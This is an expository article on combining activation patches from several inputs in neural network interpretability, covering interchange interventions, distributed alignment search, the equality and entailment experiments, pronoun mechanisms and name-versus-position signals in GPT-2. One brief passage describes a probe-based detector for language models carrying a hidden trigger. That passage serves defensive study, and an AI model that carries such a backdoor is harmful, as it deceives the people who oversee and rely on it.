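# Combining activation patches from several inputs to separate concepts in neural networks

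## Patching from one input and from several

Activation patching is a method for finding out what a neural network's internal states contribute to its output. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves part of its internal state, then runs it on a second input and overwrites the matching part with the saved values. The rest of the second run continues as usual. If the output changes, the copied part held something that affects it, and the way the output changes is a clue to what. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique.

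What the researcher copies is an activation, the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer calculates an update and adds it to that vector. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the step for position i and layer j as

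h_i(j) = h_i(j−1) + f_j( h_1(j−1), …, h_i(j−1) ),

so the new vector is the old one plus something computed from this position and all the positions before it. It follows, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) points out, that the residual stream at any depth is a sum of what the earlier components contributed. That is a sum over components, though, and it does not make the vector a sum over concepts. The function f_j is nonlinear, and a single update can depend on several concepts at once.

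A "concept" here is a reusable piece of information that can be recognised as the same across contexts, a loose definition taken from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For example, the meaning of a word is a concept, and so is the language it appears in.

Dumas and colleagues use two translation prompts, one from French to Chinese for the word "lemon" and one from German to Italian for the word "book". Each begins with five example translations. Here, the lemon prompt is the base input, whose run the researcher alters, and the book prompt is the source input, which supplies the activations. Heimersheim and Nanda call the base the "destination", while Dumas and colleagues call it the "target", as does *When Meanings Meet* (2026), a later study that uses the same kind of patch. Without patching, the base run outputs the Chinese word for lemon. When Dumas and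 colleagues copied the last token's residual stream from source to base in the upper half of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, the output became "libro", the Italian word for book.

### What a single source leaves open

The patch changed both the meaning and the language of the output, which has two possible explanations. The vector may hold meaning and language separately, in which case the patch carried both across, or it may hold "the Italian word for book" as a single item with no separable parts. Copying the whole vector gives "libro" in either case.

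The obvious remedy is a better-matched source prompt, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for ordinary patching. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a source with the same sentence in Italian varies the language, while "The Louvre is in" varies the landmark. A pair of prompts ending in "the city of" and "the country of" varies which fact about the landmark the model has to recall. Whatever the two prompts share stays the same, because the patch replaces it with matching information. A patch can therefore trace only what differs. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find the components that deal with the specific person but miss any that only register a political leader.

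Matched prompts also can't show whether a network stores language separately from meaning, because the output language is the same in both prompts. If a state is copied from one Italian-output prompt to another, the answer stays Italian whether language and meaning are separable or completely fused. Testing whether the network can use a meaning from one input with a language from another requires building a state that combines the two. Such a state, inserted into the base run, is a multi-source patch.

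### Three ways of combining sources

The most literal way to combine patches from several inputs is to apply each one to a different part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines the general operation, which takes sources s1 to sk and sets of internal variables X1 to Xk, and fixes each set Xj at the value it has in the run on sj. The sets must not overlap, since otherwise two sources would supply values for the same variable.

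The simplest non-overlapping parts are different token positions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with the language model GPT-2 in *pyvene*, a paper on a software library for such experiments. Their base prompt is "The capital of Spain is". They copied into it the early-layer vector at "language" from "The language of Spain is" and the one at "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is". "Italian" then appeared among the five most likely next tokens, though it is not the right answer to any of the three prompts. Because the demonstration uses one base prompt and a lenient criterion, it illustrates the operation but is weak evidence about GPT-2. The researchers got the same result when they first patched "language" into the Italy run and then copied a later state from that altered run into the base.

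Often both concepts sit in the same vector, and then the researcher has to divide the vector itself. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of activations. One can replace the part of a vector that lies along those directions and leave the part at right angles alone. With two perpendicular subspaces, and P and Q for the projections onto them, the patched vector is

h_new = h_base + P(h_s1 − h_base) + Q(h_s2 − h_base).

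The first subspace takes its value from the first source, the second from the second source, and everything else remains exactly as it was in the base run. Geiger and colleagues treat this as a change of coordinates: rotate the vector, swap some of the new coordinates, rotate back. The assumption is a strong one, that each concept has its own subspace and that the researcher has found it. (Distributed alignment search, a method that learns the rotation, is one way of looking.)

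Averaging does without that search. Collect several source inputs that share one concept and differ in the other, say prompts about books in five languages, and insert the mean of their activations. If the state for concept C in language ℓ is a sum, z(C) + z(ℓ), then the mean over k languages is

z(C) + (1/k) · [ z(ℓ1) + … + z(ℓk) ].

Averaging preserves the meaning at full strength because the sources share it. It also combines their languages into an average language, which the method assumes is harmless. Dumas and colleagues limited the effect of this average language by inserting the mean only over the word to be translated, so the rest of the base prompt still specified the output language. They argued that if meaning and language were fused, the mean would be an incoherent mixture and translation should suffer. The method also assumes that the sources share nothing else important, because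 averaging would preserve that as well as the concept.

The third way is to average the activations over a group of inputs with one value of a concept, average them over a group with another value, and subtract one average from the other. The result, called the difference in means, is a direction that one can add to the base activation, usually after multiplying the direction by some strength. Adding a direction during a run to change the output is called steering. Steering can also use directions that don't come from averages. For example, Wu and colleagues steered a small story-writing model by adding the stored vector for the word "happy" or "sad" at every layer.

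Steering leaves every part of the base activation orthogonal to the added direction unchanged. Along that direction, it shifts the existing value, whereas a patch would replace it, so steering overshoots if the base already has the new value of the concept. The two groups of prompts must also match in everything except the concept. If the book prompts are mostly Italian and the lemon prompts mostly Chinese, the difference between their means also includes much of the difference between Italian and Chinese. A crossed design, with equal numbers of prompts for every combination of object and language, guards against this.

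### When concepts add

Averaging and subtracting both lean on the idea that concepts add up, and it is possible to say exactly what that means. Let h(a,b) be the activation when the first concept has value a and the second has value b. Then

h(a,b) = m + u(a) + v(b) + r(a,b).

Here m is the mean over all combinations, u(a) is how far the average for a lies from m, and v(b) is the same for b. The last term, r(a,b), is the interaction, defined as whatever the other terms leave over. Any set of activations therefore fits the equation exactly. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a version with three variables in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, and stress that it is an identity, not an approximation. The empirical questions are whether r is small and whether the network uses it.

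Four inputs are enough for a test. Take two values of each concept and compute

h(A,x) − h(A,y) − h(B,x) + h(B,y).

The mean appears twice with a plus and twice with a minus, and so drops out. So does each u and each v. Only interactions remain, and if the concepts add, the result is zero. Suppose the activations have just two numbers, A and B are two meanings, and x and y are two languages:

| | language x | language y |
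|---|---|---|
| meaning A | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |
| meaning B | (7, 1) | (7, 5) |

Going from A to B in language x adds (4, 0), so from the first three states we would expect the fourth, B in language y, to be (3, 4) + (4, 0) = (7, 4). The network actually produces (7, 5). The test gives the difference, (0, 1), which comes from the combination of this meaning and this language rather than from either alone.

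That discrepancy affects each way of combining sources differently. Suppose the first number is the "meaning" subspace. Copying it from (B,x) into (A,y) gives (7, 4), a state that none of the four inputs produces, and only an experiment can show whether later layers treat it like (7, 5). The mean over both languages for B is (7, 3), which has the right meaning and a language value halfway between the two. The difference in means between B and A is (4, 0.5), but the true step is (4, 0) in language x and (4, 1) in language y, so the averaged direction is slightly wrong for both. An unbalanced comparison, with A only in language x and B only in language y, has a much larger error: the difference is (4, 4), and most of its second number comes from language.

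Two concepts can score zero on the test and still share a subspace. Suppose switching the meaning adds 4 to a single number and switching the language adds 3 to the same number. The four states are 0, 3, 4 and 7, so the test gives exactly zero, and subtraction recovers either step perfectly. But swapping subspaces could not separate the two concepts, because they share their only direction. In Dumas and colleagues' example of independent storage, meaning and language must lie at right angles as well as add.

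How close real networks come to being additive depends on the depth. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that in a model whose states combined a task with a current token, additivity broke down in the last two layers. The paper's explanation is that states near the output become dominated by the coming prediction, which depends on task and token jointly. Effects on the output can also add, but this is a separate question from whether the stored vectors do. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) used a regression to predict the change in a model's output from which of three groups of components had been removed. Including every interaction between the groups raised the share of variance explained only from 0.572 to 0.578, so the interactions were close to negligible, though more than 40 per cent of the variance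 remained unexplained either way.

An interaction can also contain the calculation being studied, in which case discarding r as noise discards the calculation too. Arora and colleagues gave language models prompts saying that a conference runs from January to March and asking which month is the same length of time after May. The interval depends on the first two months together, so it has to be in an interaction rather than in a term for a single month. In the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B, removing the interaction between those two months did the most damage around layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, the damage came from removing the three-way interaction, which by then tracked the answer. When the experimenters kept only the mean and that three-way term, the model did better than it had untouched. Isolating the interaction takes many prompts, however. Three slots with twelve months each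 make 1,728 prompts for a single wording, and each further slot multiplies the number by twelve.

### Reading a state and changing it

The four-input test uses only recorded activations, so it can show how the states are arranged but not whether the network uses that arrangement. Concepts are usually read from activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from them. Barez and colleagues hold that a successful probe establishes that the information is present, but that it is a mistake to claim from this that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the state and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

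Information that can be decoded from a network's activations may have little effect on its output. Wu and colleagues took prompts such as "John walked because" and "Sarah walked because", which the language model Pythia-6.9B continues with "he" or "she". A linear probe recovered the gender perfectly at almost every layer and position, but a single-direction patch trained to switch the pronoun worked at far fewer places. Arora and colleagues found a similar result for interactions between months. In the middle layers, the joint term for the second and third months tracked the interval between them as neatly as the useful term tracked its own, but removing the second and third months' term barely affected the answers.

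The same vector can be used to read a model's activations or to steer them. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for models with a hidden trigger, built from the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous. Measuring how far an activation lies along that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. This only reads the activation, which may be enough for an alarm. Adding the direction to the activation would steer the model and test a different claim. One can also combine the two approaches by using a probe to find the subspace for a property, patching only that subspace from an input with the property into one without it, and checking whether the output changes to match.

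If an intervention leaves the output unchanged, that is only weak evidence that the network did not use what the researcher removed, because a network may store the same information twice or have components that take over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on such backup behaviour in which the substitutes compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

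## Two sources in one representation: the equality and entailment experiments

To judge a patch, a researcher has to know beforehand what output it should produce. That prediction comes from a causal model, a small explicit algorithm with named variables that the network may or may not implement. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result, and then adds z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at the supposed storage location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). The causal model predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input. If the network outputs 12, and its outputs also match the causal model's predictions for other pairs of inputs, then that location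 holds the partial sum and the network uses it.

The experiment copies a whole representation from one source. Two years later, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended it to several variables that share the same neurons, each with its own source. This paper introduced the multi-source patch within a single vector.

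### Filling each subspace from its own source

The intervention extends the subspace swap described earlier to any number of sources.

1. Run the network on the base input b and on each source input s1 to sk, and record the activation at the chosen layer every time.
2. Multiply each recorded vector by the same rotation matrix R, which gives new coordinates that can each mix many neurons.
3. Divide the new coordinates into groups Y0, Y1, …, Yk. Keep the base run's values in Y0, put the first source's values into Y1, the second source's into Y2, and so on.
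4. Rotate the assembled vector back, insert it into the base run and finish the run.

If F(b) is the activation that the layer computes for input b, the new activation is

F*(b) = R⁻¹ ( Proj_Y0 R F(b) + Σ_j Proj_Yj R F(s_j) ),

where Proj_Yj keeps the coordinates in group Yj and sets the rest to zero.

### A network that computes AND

Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 1 for true or 0 for false, and computes

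h1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°
h2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°.

It answers "true" if the score h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero.

| Input | h1 | h2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Only [1, 1] scores above zero, so the network computes logical AND without error. The causal model has one variable for each input and an output that is true when both variables are true. Patching shows that the network does not store the first variable in h1 and the second in h2. If it did, combining h1 from a run on [1, 1] with h2 from a run on [0, 1] would make both variables true, and the patched network would answer "true". Instead, its score is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and it answers "false".

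The guess fails because each hidden unit mixes both inputs. In the run on [1, 1], h1 is 0.60 and not 0.94, since the second input has taken 0.34 away from it. Rotating by −20° undoes the mixing:

y1 = h1 cos 20° + h2 sin 20° = x1
y2 = −h1 sin 20° + h2 cos 20° = x2.

If y1 comes from [1, 1] and y2 from [0, 1], both are 1. Rotating (1, 1) back gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. These values give a score of 0.08, so the network now correctly outputs "true".

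A researcher who chose other sources could have missed the problem. With h1 from [1, 0], h2 from [0, 1] and no rotation, the score is 0.94 + 0.94 − 1.8 = 0.08, which gives the right answer even though no input to this network produces that state. Of the sixteen ways to choose the two sources, fifteen give the predicted answer without any rotation, so the wrong alignment would score 94 per cent. But a patch that always produced "false" would score 75 per cent, because only four of the sixteen combinations should come out true.

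A second source isn't strictly necessary for the AND network. Its two subspaces fill the whole layer, so replacing both leaves nothing of the base, and copying h1 from [1, 1] into a base run on [0, 1] fails in the same way.

### Learning the rotation

For two hidden units one can work out the rotation with a pencil. Before 2023, researchers looking for a variable in a larger network tried one set of neurons after another. There are about 600 million ways to pick 16 neurons out of 32, and even an exhaustive search would miss a variable spread over neurons that also serve other purposes. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, instead treats the entries of R as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks themselves. It chooses R to minimise

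Σ over b, s1, …, sk of Loss( network's output on b after the patch, causal model's output on b after the matching patch ).

The loss is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the causal model's answer. The network's weights stay fixed, so training can only change where the patch is made. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable.

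Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) then measures how well the alignment works. With n inputs and k sources it is

IIA = (1 / n^(k+1)) · Σ over b, s1, …, sk of [ network's patched answer = causal model's patched answer ],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. In practice one estimates it from a sample. For causal models with two intermediate variables, Geiger and colleagues mixed two kinds of example at random. Some replaced both variables, each from its own source, and others replaced one variable from one source. Their accuracies cover the mixture, so there is no separate figure for the two-source patches.

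Examples that replace one variable test whether the other keeps its base value, while examples that replace both test whether the network can use a pair of values from different inputs. Neither kind tests anything outside the causal model's output, so a later variant, multi-task DAS, also trains the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged. A search guided only by outputs may also find directions that affect the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which is called the subspace illusion.

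### Comparing two comparisons

The first trained network that Geiger and colleagues examined classified whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. Its input is four objects w, x, y, z, and the correct output is (w = x) = (y = z). So (A, A, B, B) is true because both pairs match, (A, B, C, D) is true because neither does, and (A, B, C, C) is false because only one does. Psychologists have long used this task to test relational reasoning. The network had three layers, received each object as a random vector, and reached 100 per cent accuracy, including on objects that were not in its training data.

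The causal model first computes whether the left and right pairs each match, then compares the two results. Two-source patches are a demanding test of this model. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, B), which is true. The left relation comes from (C, D, E, E), where the left pair differs, and the right relation comes from (F, F, G, H), where the right pair differs. Replacing either relation alone should change the answer to false, but replacing both should keep it true, even though the network answers "false" to both sources. A subspace that merely pushed the output towards one answer would fail this test.

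In the first layer DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100 per cent. That result used eight dimensions for each relation in a layer of 16, so the two subspaces took up all the available room. Smaller ones did nearly as well: two dimensions each gave 97 per cent, and one each gave 88. The researchers also built a "localist" version of each learned rotation, which assigns every variable to the individual neurons nearest to its subspace. It reached only 73 per cent, which suggests that the relations are spread across neurons. (The paper also compares DAS with a brute-force search over neurons, but it prints identical brute-force figures for this experiment and the next, column by column, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

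Alignment fell in deeper layers, to at most 67 per cent in the second and 53 per cent in the third, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Perhaps the network has by then merged the two comparisons into an answer that no rotation can separate. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap between layers disappears when non-linear maps replace the rotation, although such maps also exceeded 80 per cent alignment on networks with random weights.

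Rotations can have that problem too. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that got the equality task right half the time. IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but rose once the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took this as confirmation that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure. That seems fair for small networks, but the rise in IIA for wide ones suggests that a long enough search will find a rotation that raises IIA even in an untrained network.

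### Entailment between words

The second experiment used BERT, a 12-layer transformer, after further training on a language inference task. Each example is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, and the model predicts whether the second must be true if the first is. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". About half the examples contain a negation, and the trained model got every example right.

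An obvious algorithm uses two true-or-false variables. One records whether the first word entails the second, ignoring the rest of the sentence. The other records whether there is a negation, in which case the algorithm reverses the relation. A two-source patch could take "negation present" from the sitar sentences and "first word does not entail second" from an unnegated pair that goes from "car" to "taxi". If both are inserted into the original taxi example, the negation should reverse "does not entail" and give the answer "entails".

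Geiger and colleagues looked for both variables in a single vector of 768 numbers, the state at the special token from which the model makes its final classification. In layer 9, IIA was 100 per cent with 256 dimensions for the word relation and another 256 for negation, and 96 per cent with 64 dimensions each. The localist alignment reached only 51 per cent. High IIA was again limited to a narrow range of layers, as the best result was 67 per cent in layer 7 and 92 per cent in layer 11.

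These accuracies, like those for the equality network, are the best of three training runs, measured on the data that trained the rotation.

### Whether a variable splits

Both networks, then, seem to contain the intermediate variables of a simple algorithm, but a perfect score doesn't establish what the subspaces contain. If the base has "dog" and "mammal", the network might store the fact that the first entails the second, or it might store the two words and compare them in a later layer. Replacing the whole subspace with that of another pair gives the same result in both cases, because the new words determine whether entailment holds. The patch therefore appears to change one yes-or-no variable even if it replaces two words.

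Telling the cases apart requires replacing part of the subspace. Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation that had found the relation and trained a second one inside its subspace, to look for a part half the size that carried one of the two words. (The appendix describes this as the word in the second sentence, but the main text refers to the first.) The causal model for this test changes one word, keeps the other, and recomputes the relation. A stored yes or no can't support that, because it doesn't record which words it came from. The replacement was always more general or more specific than the word it would be compared with, because the relation between, say, "car" and "tree" would be undefined.

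They ran the matching test on the equality network, looking for a part of the "left pair matches" subspace that carried the first object. The table gives the highest IIA for each hypothesis across all layers and all the subspace sizes they tried.

| What the subspaces should hold | Equality network | Language inference model |
|---|---|---|
| Both intermediate variables | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One relation only | 0.99 | 1.00 |
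| Identity of one object or word | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Identity of one object or word, inside the relation's subspace | 0.51 | 0.98 |

The apparent entailment variable could be separated almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Geiger and colleagues conclude that it was a "data structure" holding those identities, which the model had not yet compared. The equality variable could not be separated this way, and a search of the whole first layer also failed to find the first object (0.52), so its identity was not stored elsewhere in that layer in a form that a rotation could isolate. This evidence suggests that the equality network had computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities, whereas the language model still represented its input words.

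I trust the contrast between the two results more than either result alone. The negative result for equality depends on a search limited to rotations and one subspace size. The positive result for entailment could use another control. A word more general than "dog" is likely to be the general member of its own pair too, so copying only a yes-or-no signal from that pair might often give the predicted answer. The paper has no separate score for cases where copying that signal would give a different answer from the predicted one.

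### Learning the sizes as well

DAS leaves the researcher to guess how many dimensions each variable needs. In a layer of 1,024 dimensions there are 1,024 possible sizes, and a full search would train a rotation for each. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced the search with more learning, in a method they named Boundless DAS. It lines up the rotated coordinates in order and learns the boundaries between one variable's stretch and the next. The weight of coordinate i for variable j is

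M_j(i) = sigmoid( (i − b_j) / β ) · sigmoid( (b_(j+1) − i) / β ),

where b_j and b_(j+1) are the boundaries and the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At first β is large and the edges are blurred, so coordinates near a boundary take a blend of base and source values, and gradient descent can tell which way to move the boundary. Training gradually shrinks β until every weight is close to 0 or 1. For the final test the researchers round the weights, which restores an ordinary subspace swap.

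They applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to answer yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. A causal model that checks the lower limit reached an IIA of 0.90, and one that checks both limits separately reached 0.86. IIA can exceed task accuracy because a patch sometimes moves the model into a better state. Two other algorithms would solve the task equally well, one using the distance from the midpoint of the price range and the other treating the range as a single item. These reached only 0.70 and 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the space.

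Wu and colleagues also trained a rotation on one price range, 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and tested it on another, 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first and 0.95 on the second. It was 0.83 when the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes and no. In a model with random weights, Boundless DAS found alignments scoring up to 69 per cent, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and it could even find a subspace that shifted the output towards the words "dog" and "give". But the random model's IIA fell to zero on the transfer tests. A high score on the original prompts is therefore much weaker evidence than a score that stays high when the prompt changes.

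The Boundless DAS formula accepts any number of sources, but the Alpaca experiments used one source per patch. They support the claim that Alpaca computes the two price checks, but did not test whether it can combine a lower-limit check from one prompt with an upper-limit check from another.

### Three routes to a pronoun

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses Boundless DAS to study a task in which several concepts compete for the same output. A text introduces a technician who goes by "they", mentions a customer who goes by "she", and leaves a blank for the technician's pronoun. People almost never get this wrong. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right pronoun 83 per cent of the time without a customer in the text and 51 per cent of the time with one.

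The study proposes three mechanisms for choosing a pronoun. Group binding retrieves the pronoun that the text attached to the technician ("they"). Recency repeats the last pronoun mentioned ("she"). Stereotype supplies the one the model associates with the occupation ("he"). The researchers built three sets of 14,400 base and source pairs, each intended to separate one mechanism from the other two, and searched for the corresponding subspaces in six models. They found every mechanism in every model, with best IIAs from 0.60 to 1.00 in the initial search over layers, but no mechanism ranked first in all six.

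Each rotation could score well even if the three subspaces overlapped, so Trinley and colleagues froze the rotations and tested each on all three datasets. In Gemma-2-9B, the recency rotation scored 0.99 on the recency data, 0.12 on the group binding data and 0 on the stereotype data. The group binding and stereotype rotations did poorly on the recency data and better on the other two datasets. They conclude that recency has its own subspace, while group binding and stereotype largely share one.

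The separation is less clean than Gemma's results suggest. In four of the six models, the recency rotation also scored highest on the data meant to isolate group binding. The printed example of that data may explain why. Its source text contains only one pronoun, so the technician's pronoun is also the most recent. The paper also gives conflicting layers for the mechanisms in OLMo-2-7B, so its account of their location needs caution.

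Removing attention heads, which carry information between token positions, gave further support for the overlap. In OLMo-2-1B, removing 11 heads that carry the pairing of occupation and pronoun cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by 0.07. In most models, no such small set of heads carried the repetition of recent pronouns. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where removing a single head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, as one would expect if recency had been overriding the right answer.

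The paper's main figure is that the three mechanisms together account for 91 to 99.5 per cent of behaviour. It measures how closely a weighted mixture of the three predictions matches the models' pronoun probabilities after patches that copied the whole vector, with no rotation, so it doesn't come from the learned subspaces. High scores are easy to reach on this measure, since group binding alone scored between 70 and 98 per cent. Dropping group binding from the mixture made little difference, and in OLMo-2-13B it improved the match from 0.953 to 0.975. Patching a subspace can therefore change the model's answer even if the subspace adds little to a prediction of what the model does.

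Trinley and colleagues trained a separate rotation for each mechanism and drew each patch from one source. That procedure does not keep the subspaces at right angles, so two of them could overlap. The August 2026 study *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* also swaps values from one source at a time, along a single learned direction. A two-source version of the pronoun experiment would take the bound pronoun from one text and the most recent pronoun from another, under one shared rotation. This would show directly whether the model can use them independently.

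## Separating names from positions in a text

The pronoun experiments separated competing mechanisms by searching for a subspace for each. Researchers can also partly separate mechanisms before any search, by writing source inputs for which the mechanisms lead to different answers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences.

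### The name to avoid

Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of them, in late layers, attend to one of the earlier names and copy it to the output. Four heads in slightly earlier layers steer that attention away from "John". These four work at the last token of the prompt and attend mainly to the second "John", but it isn't obvious what they pass on. It could be the name, so that the later heads avoid "John" wherever it appears, or a position, so that the later heads avoid whichever name appears where the first "John" did.

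Either signal would rule out the same word in this sentence. Making Mary the giver doesn't separate the signals, because it changes both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues therefore combined three edits: replacing both names with random ones, swapping the two names in the opening clause, and changing which person acts. They then copied the four heads' outputs from each resulting type of source input into the base run.

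They measured the effect as a logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token. The table shows how each type of source would look for the example sentence, along with the average result.

| Source sentence | Repeated name | Place of its first occurrence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave (unpatched) | same | same | 3.55 |
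| Anna and Tom …, Tom gave | unrelated | same | 2.45 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | exchanged | same | 1.77 |
| John and Mary …, John gave | same | exchanged | −0.99 |
| Tom and Anna …, Tom gave | unrelated | exchanged | −1.96 |
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | exchanged | exchanged | −3.16 |

Changing the position alone makes the model favour "John" on average, while it still favours "Mary" when only the name changes. The four heads therefore carry both signals, and position has more influence. Changing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, whatever the name, and changing the name lowers it by 1.8 to 2.2.

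These figures also allow the four-input test for additivity, applied to outputs instead of activations. With the name and position each either kept or exchanged, the test gives 3.55 − 1.77 + 0.99 − 3.16 = −0.39, which is small compared with either effect. Wang and colleagues fitted the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name,

where each variable is 1 if it matches the base and −1 if it is exchanged, and an unrelated name counts as 0. The average error was 7 per cent of the unpatched difference. All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, so adding a constant would improve the fit.

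The position signal probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues patched in the four heads' output from sentences with a longer beginning but the same distance, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. The signal seems to come from heads in earlier layers that detect repetition. Patching these earlier heads had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the four later heads when the source sentences changed the position, but less than 8 per cent when they changed only the names.

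### A test for separating the two signals

Each of these patches copied the heads' entire output, so name and position always came from the same source. Comparing several sources showed that both were present, but not that one could be replaced without the other. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding the variables of a causal model inside a network, and one of its tasks is to replace the name or the position separately. A successful method should be able to take only the position from the source in which Mary gives the drink and keep the name John.

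Mueller and colleagues repeated the earlier patches on new sentences and fitted

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 · position + 0.768 · name.

The paper's appendix mixes up the descriptions of two source types, but the new weights are similar enough to the old ones that the error is probably only in the wording. The formula predicts 2.82 without a patch, −1.19 when the patch swaps only the position, and 1.29 when it swaps only the name. A method's score is the mean squared error between these predictions and the values measured in GPT-2 small, so lower is better.

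| Method | What it replaces | Error for position | Error for name |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | directions from a learned rotation | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Mask on neurons | a learned selection of single coordinates | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Mask on principal components | a learned selection of the directions along which activations vary most | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | the full output of chosen heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

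Mueller and colleagues read these scores as evidence that the two variables can be separated, but the evidence is much better for position than for name. Exchanging the position should move the logit difference by 4.01, so a patch that did nothing would add about 16 to the squared error wherever the position ought to change. An error near 2 is far below that. Exchanging the name should move the difference by only 1.54, so a patch that did nothing would add about 2.4. The best score for the name, 2.08, is only slightly lower. Some of the error comes from ordinary variation between sentences, since the causal model predicts the same value for all sentences of a type, but we can't tell how much from the scores.

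The results for whole heads also suggest some overlap between name and position. Mueller and colleagues assigned three heads to position and the fourth to the name, but one of the position heads, used alone, had a slightly lower error for the name (2.80) than the name head did (2.82).

The benchmark reports name-and-position scores only for GPT-2 small, but it includes a similar task for three larger models. Each prompt states the colour of an object, asks for that colour and offers four options labelled with letters. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the options are labelled A, B, C and D in the base, where the fourth is right, and K, M, R and T in the source, where the second is right. Replacing the base's position with the source's should produce "B", the second letter in the base. Replacing the letter instead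 should produce "M". The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers.

| Method | Position: Gemma-2 2B | Position: Llama-3.1 8B | Position: Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Letter: Gemma-2 2B | Letter: Llama-3.1 8B | Letter: Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 77 | 78 | 95 | 94 | 86 |
| Mask on neurons | 63 | 66 | 60 | 84 | 86 | 46 |
| Mask on principal components | 52 | 53 | 54 | 57 | 65 | 22 |
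| Mask on sparse autoencoder features | 51 | 58 | not run | 73 | 80 | not run |
| Whole vector | 44 | 46 | 49 | 61 | 77 | 35 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. DAS has an advantage because it is the only method in the table that learns new directions from the causal model's answers. It reached 91 to 100 per cent for position in its best layer. Copying the whole vector reached 99 to 100 per cent for the letter in some layer of every model, but such a score is guaranteed near the output, where the vector already determines the answer. On a harder set of school science questions, DAS averaged 76 per cent for position in Gemma and 74 per cent in Llama.

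### Keeping track of who goes with what

In the sentence about the drink, the model only has to rule out a name. Most texts also require it to remember which things belong together, which researchers call binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked where Bob lives. To answer "Bangkok", a model has to remember which country goes with Bob, not just which people and countries the text mentions.

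Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model attaches one abstract label to both "Alice" and "France", and a different label to both "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country whose label matches his. They supposed that the model adds the label to its representation of the word:

state at name e in pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)
state at country a in pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k).

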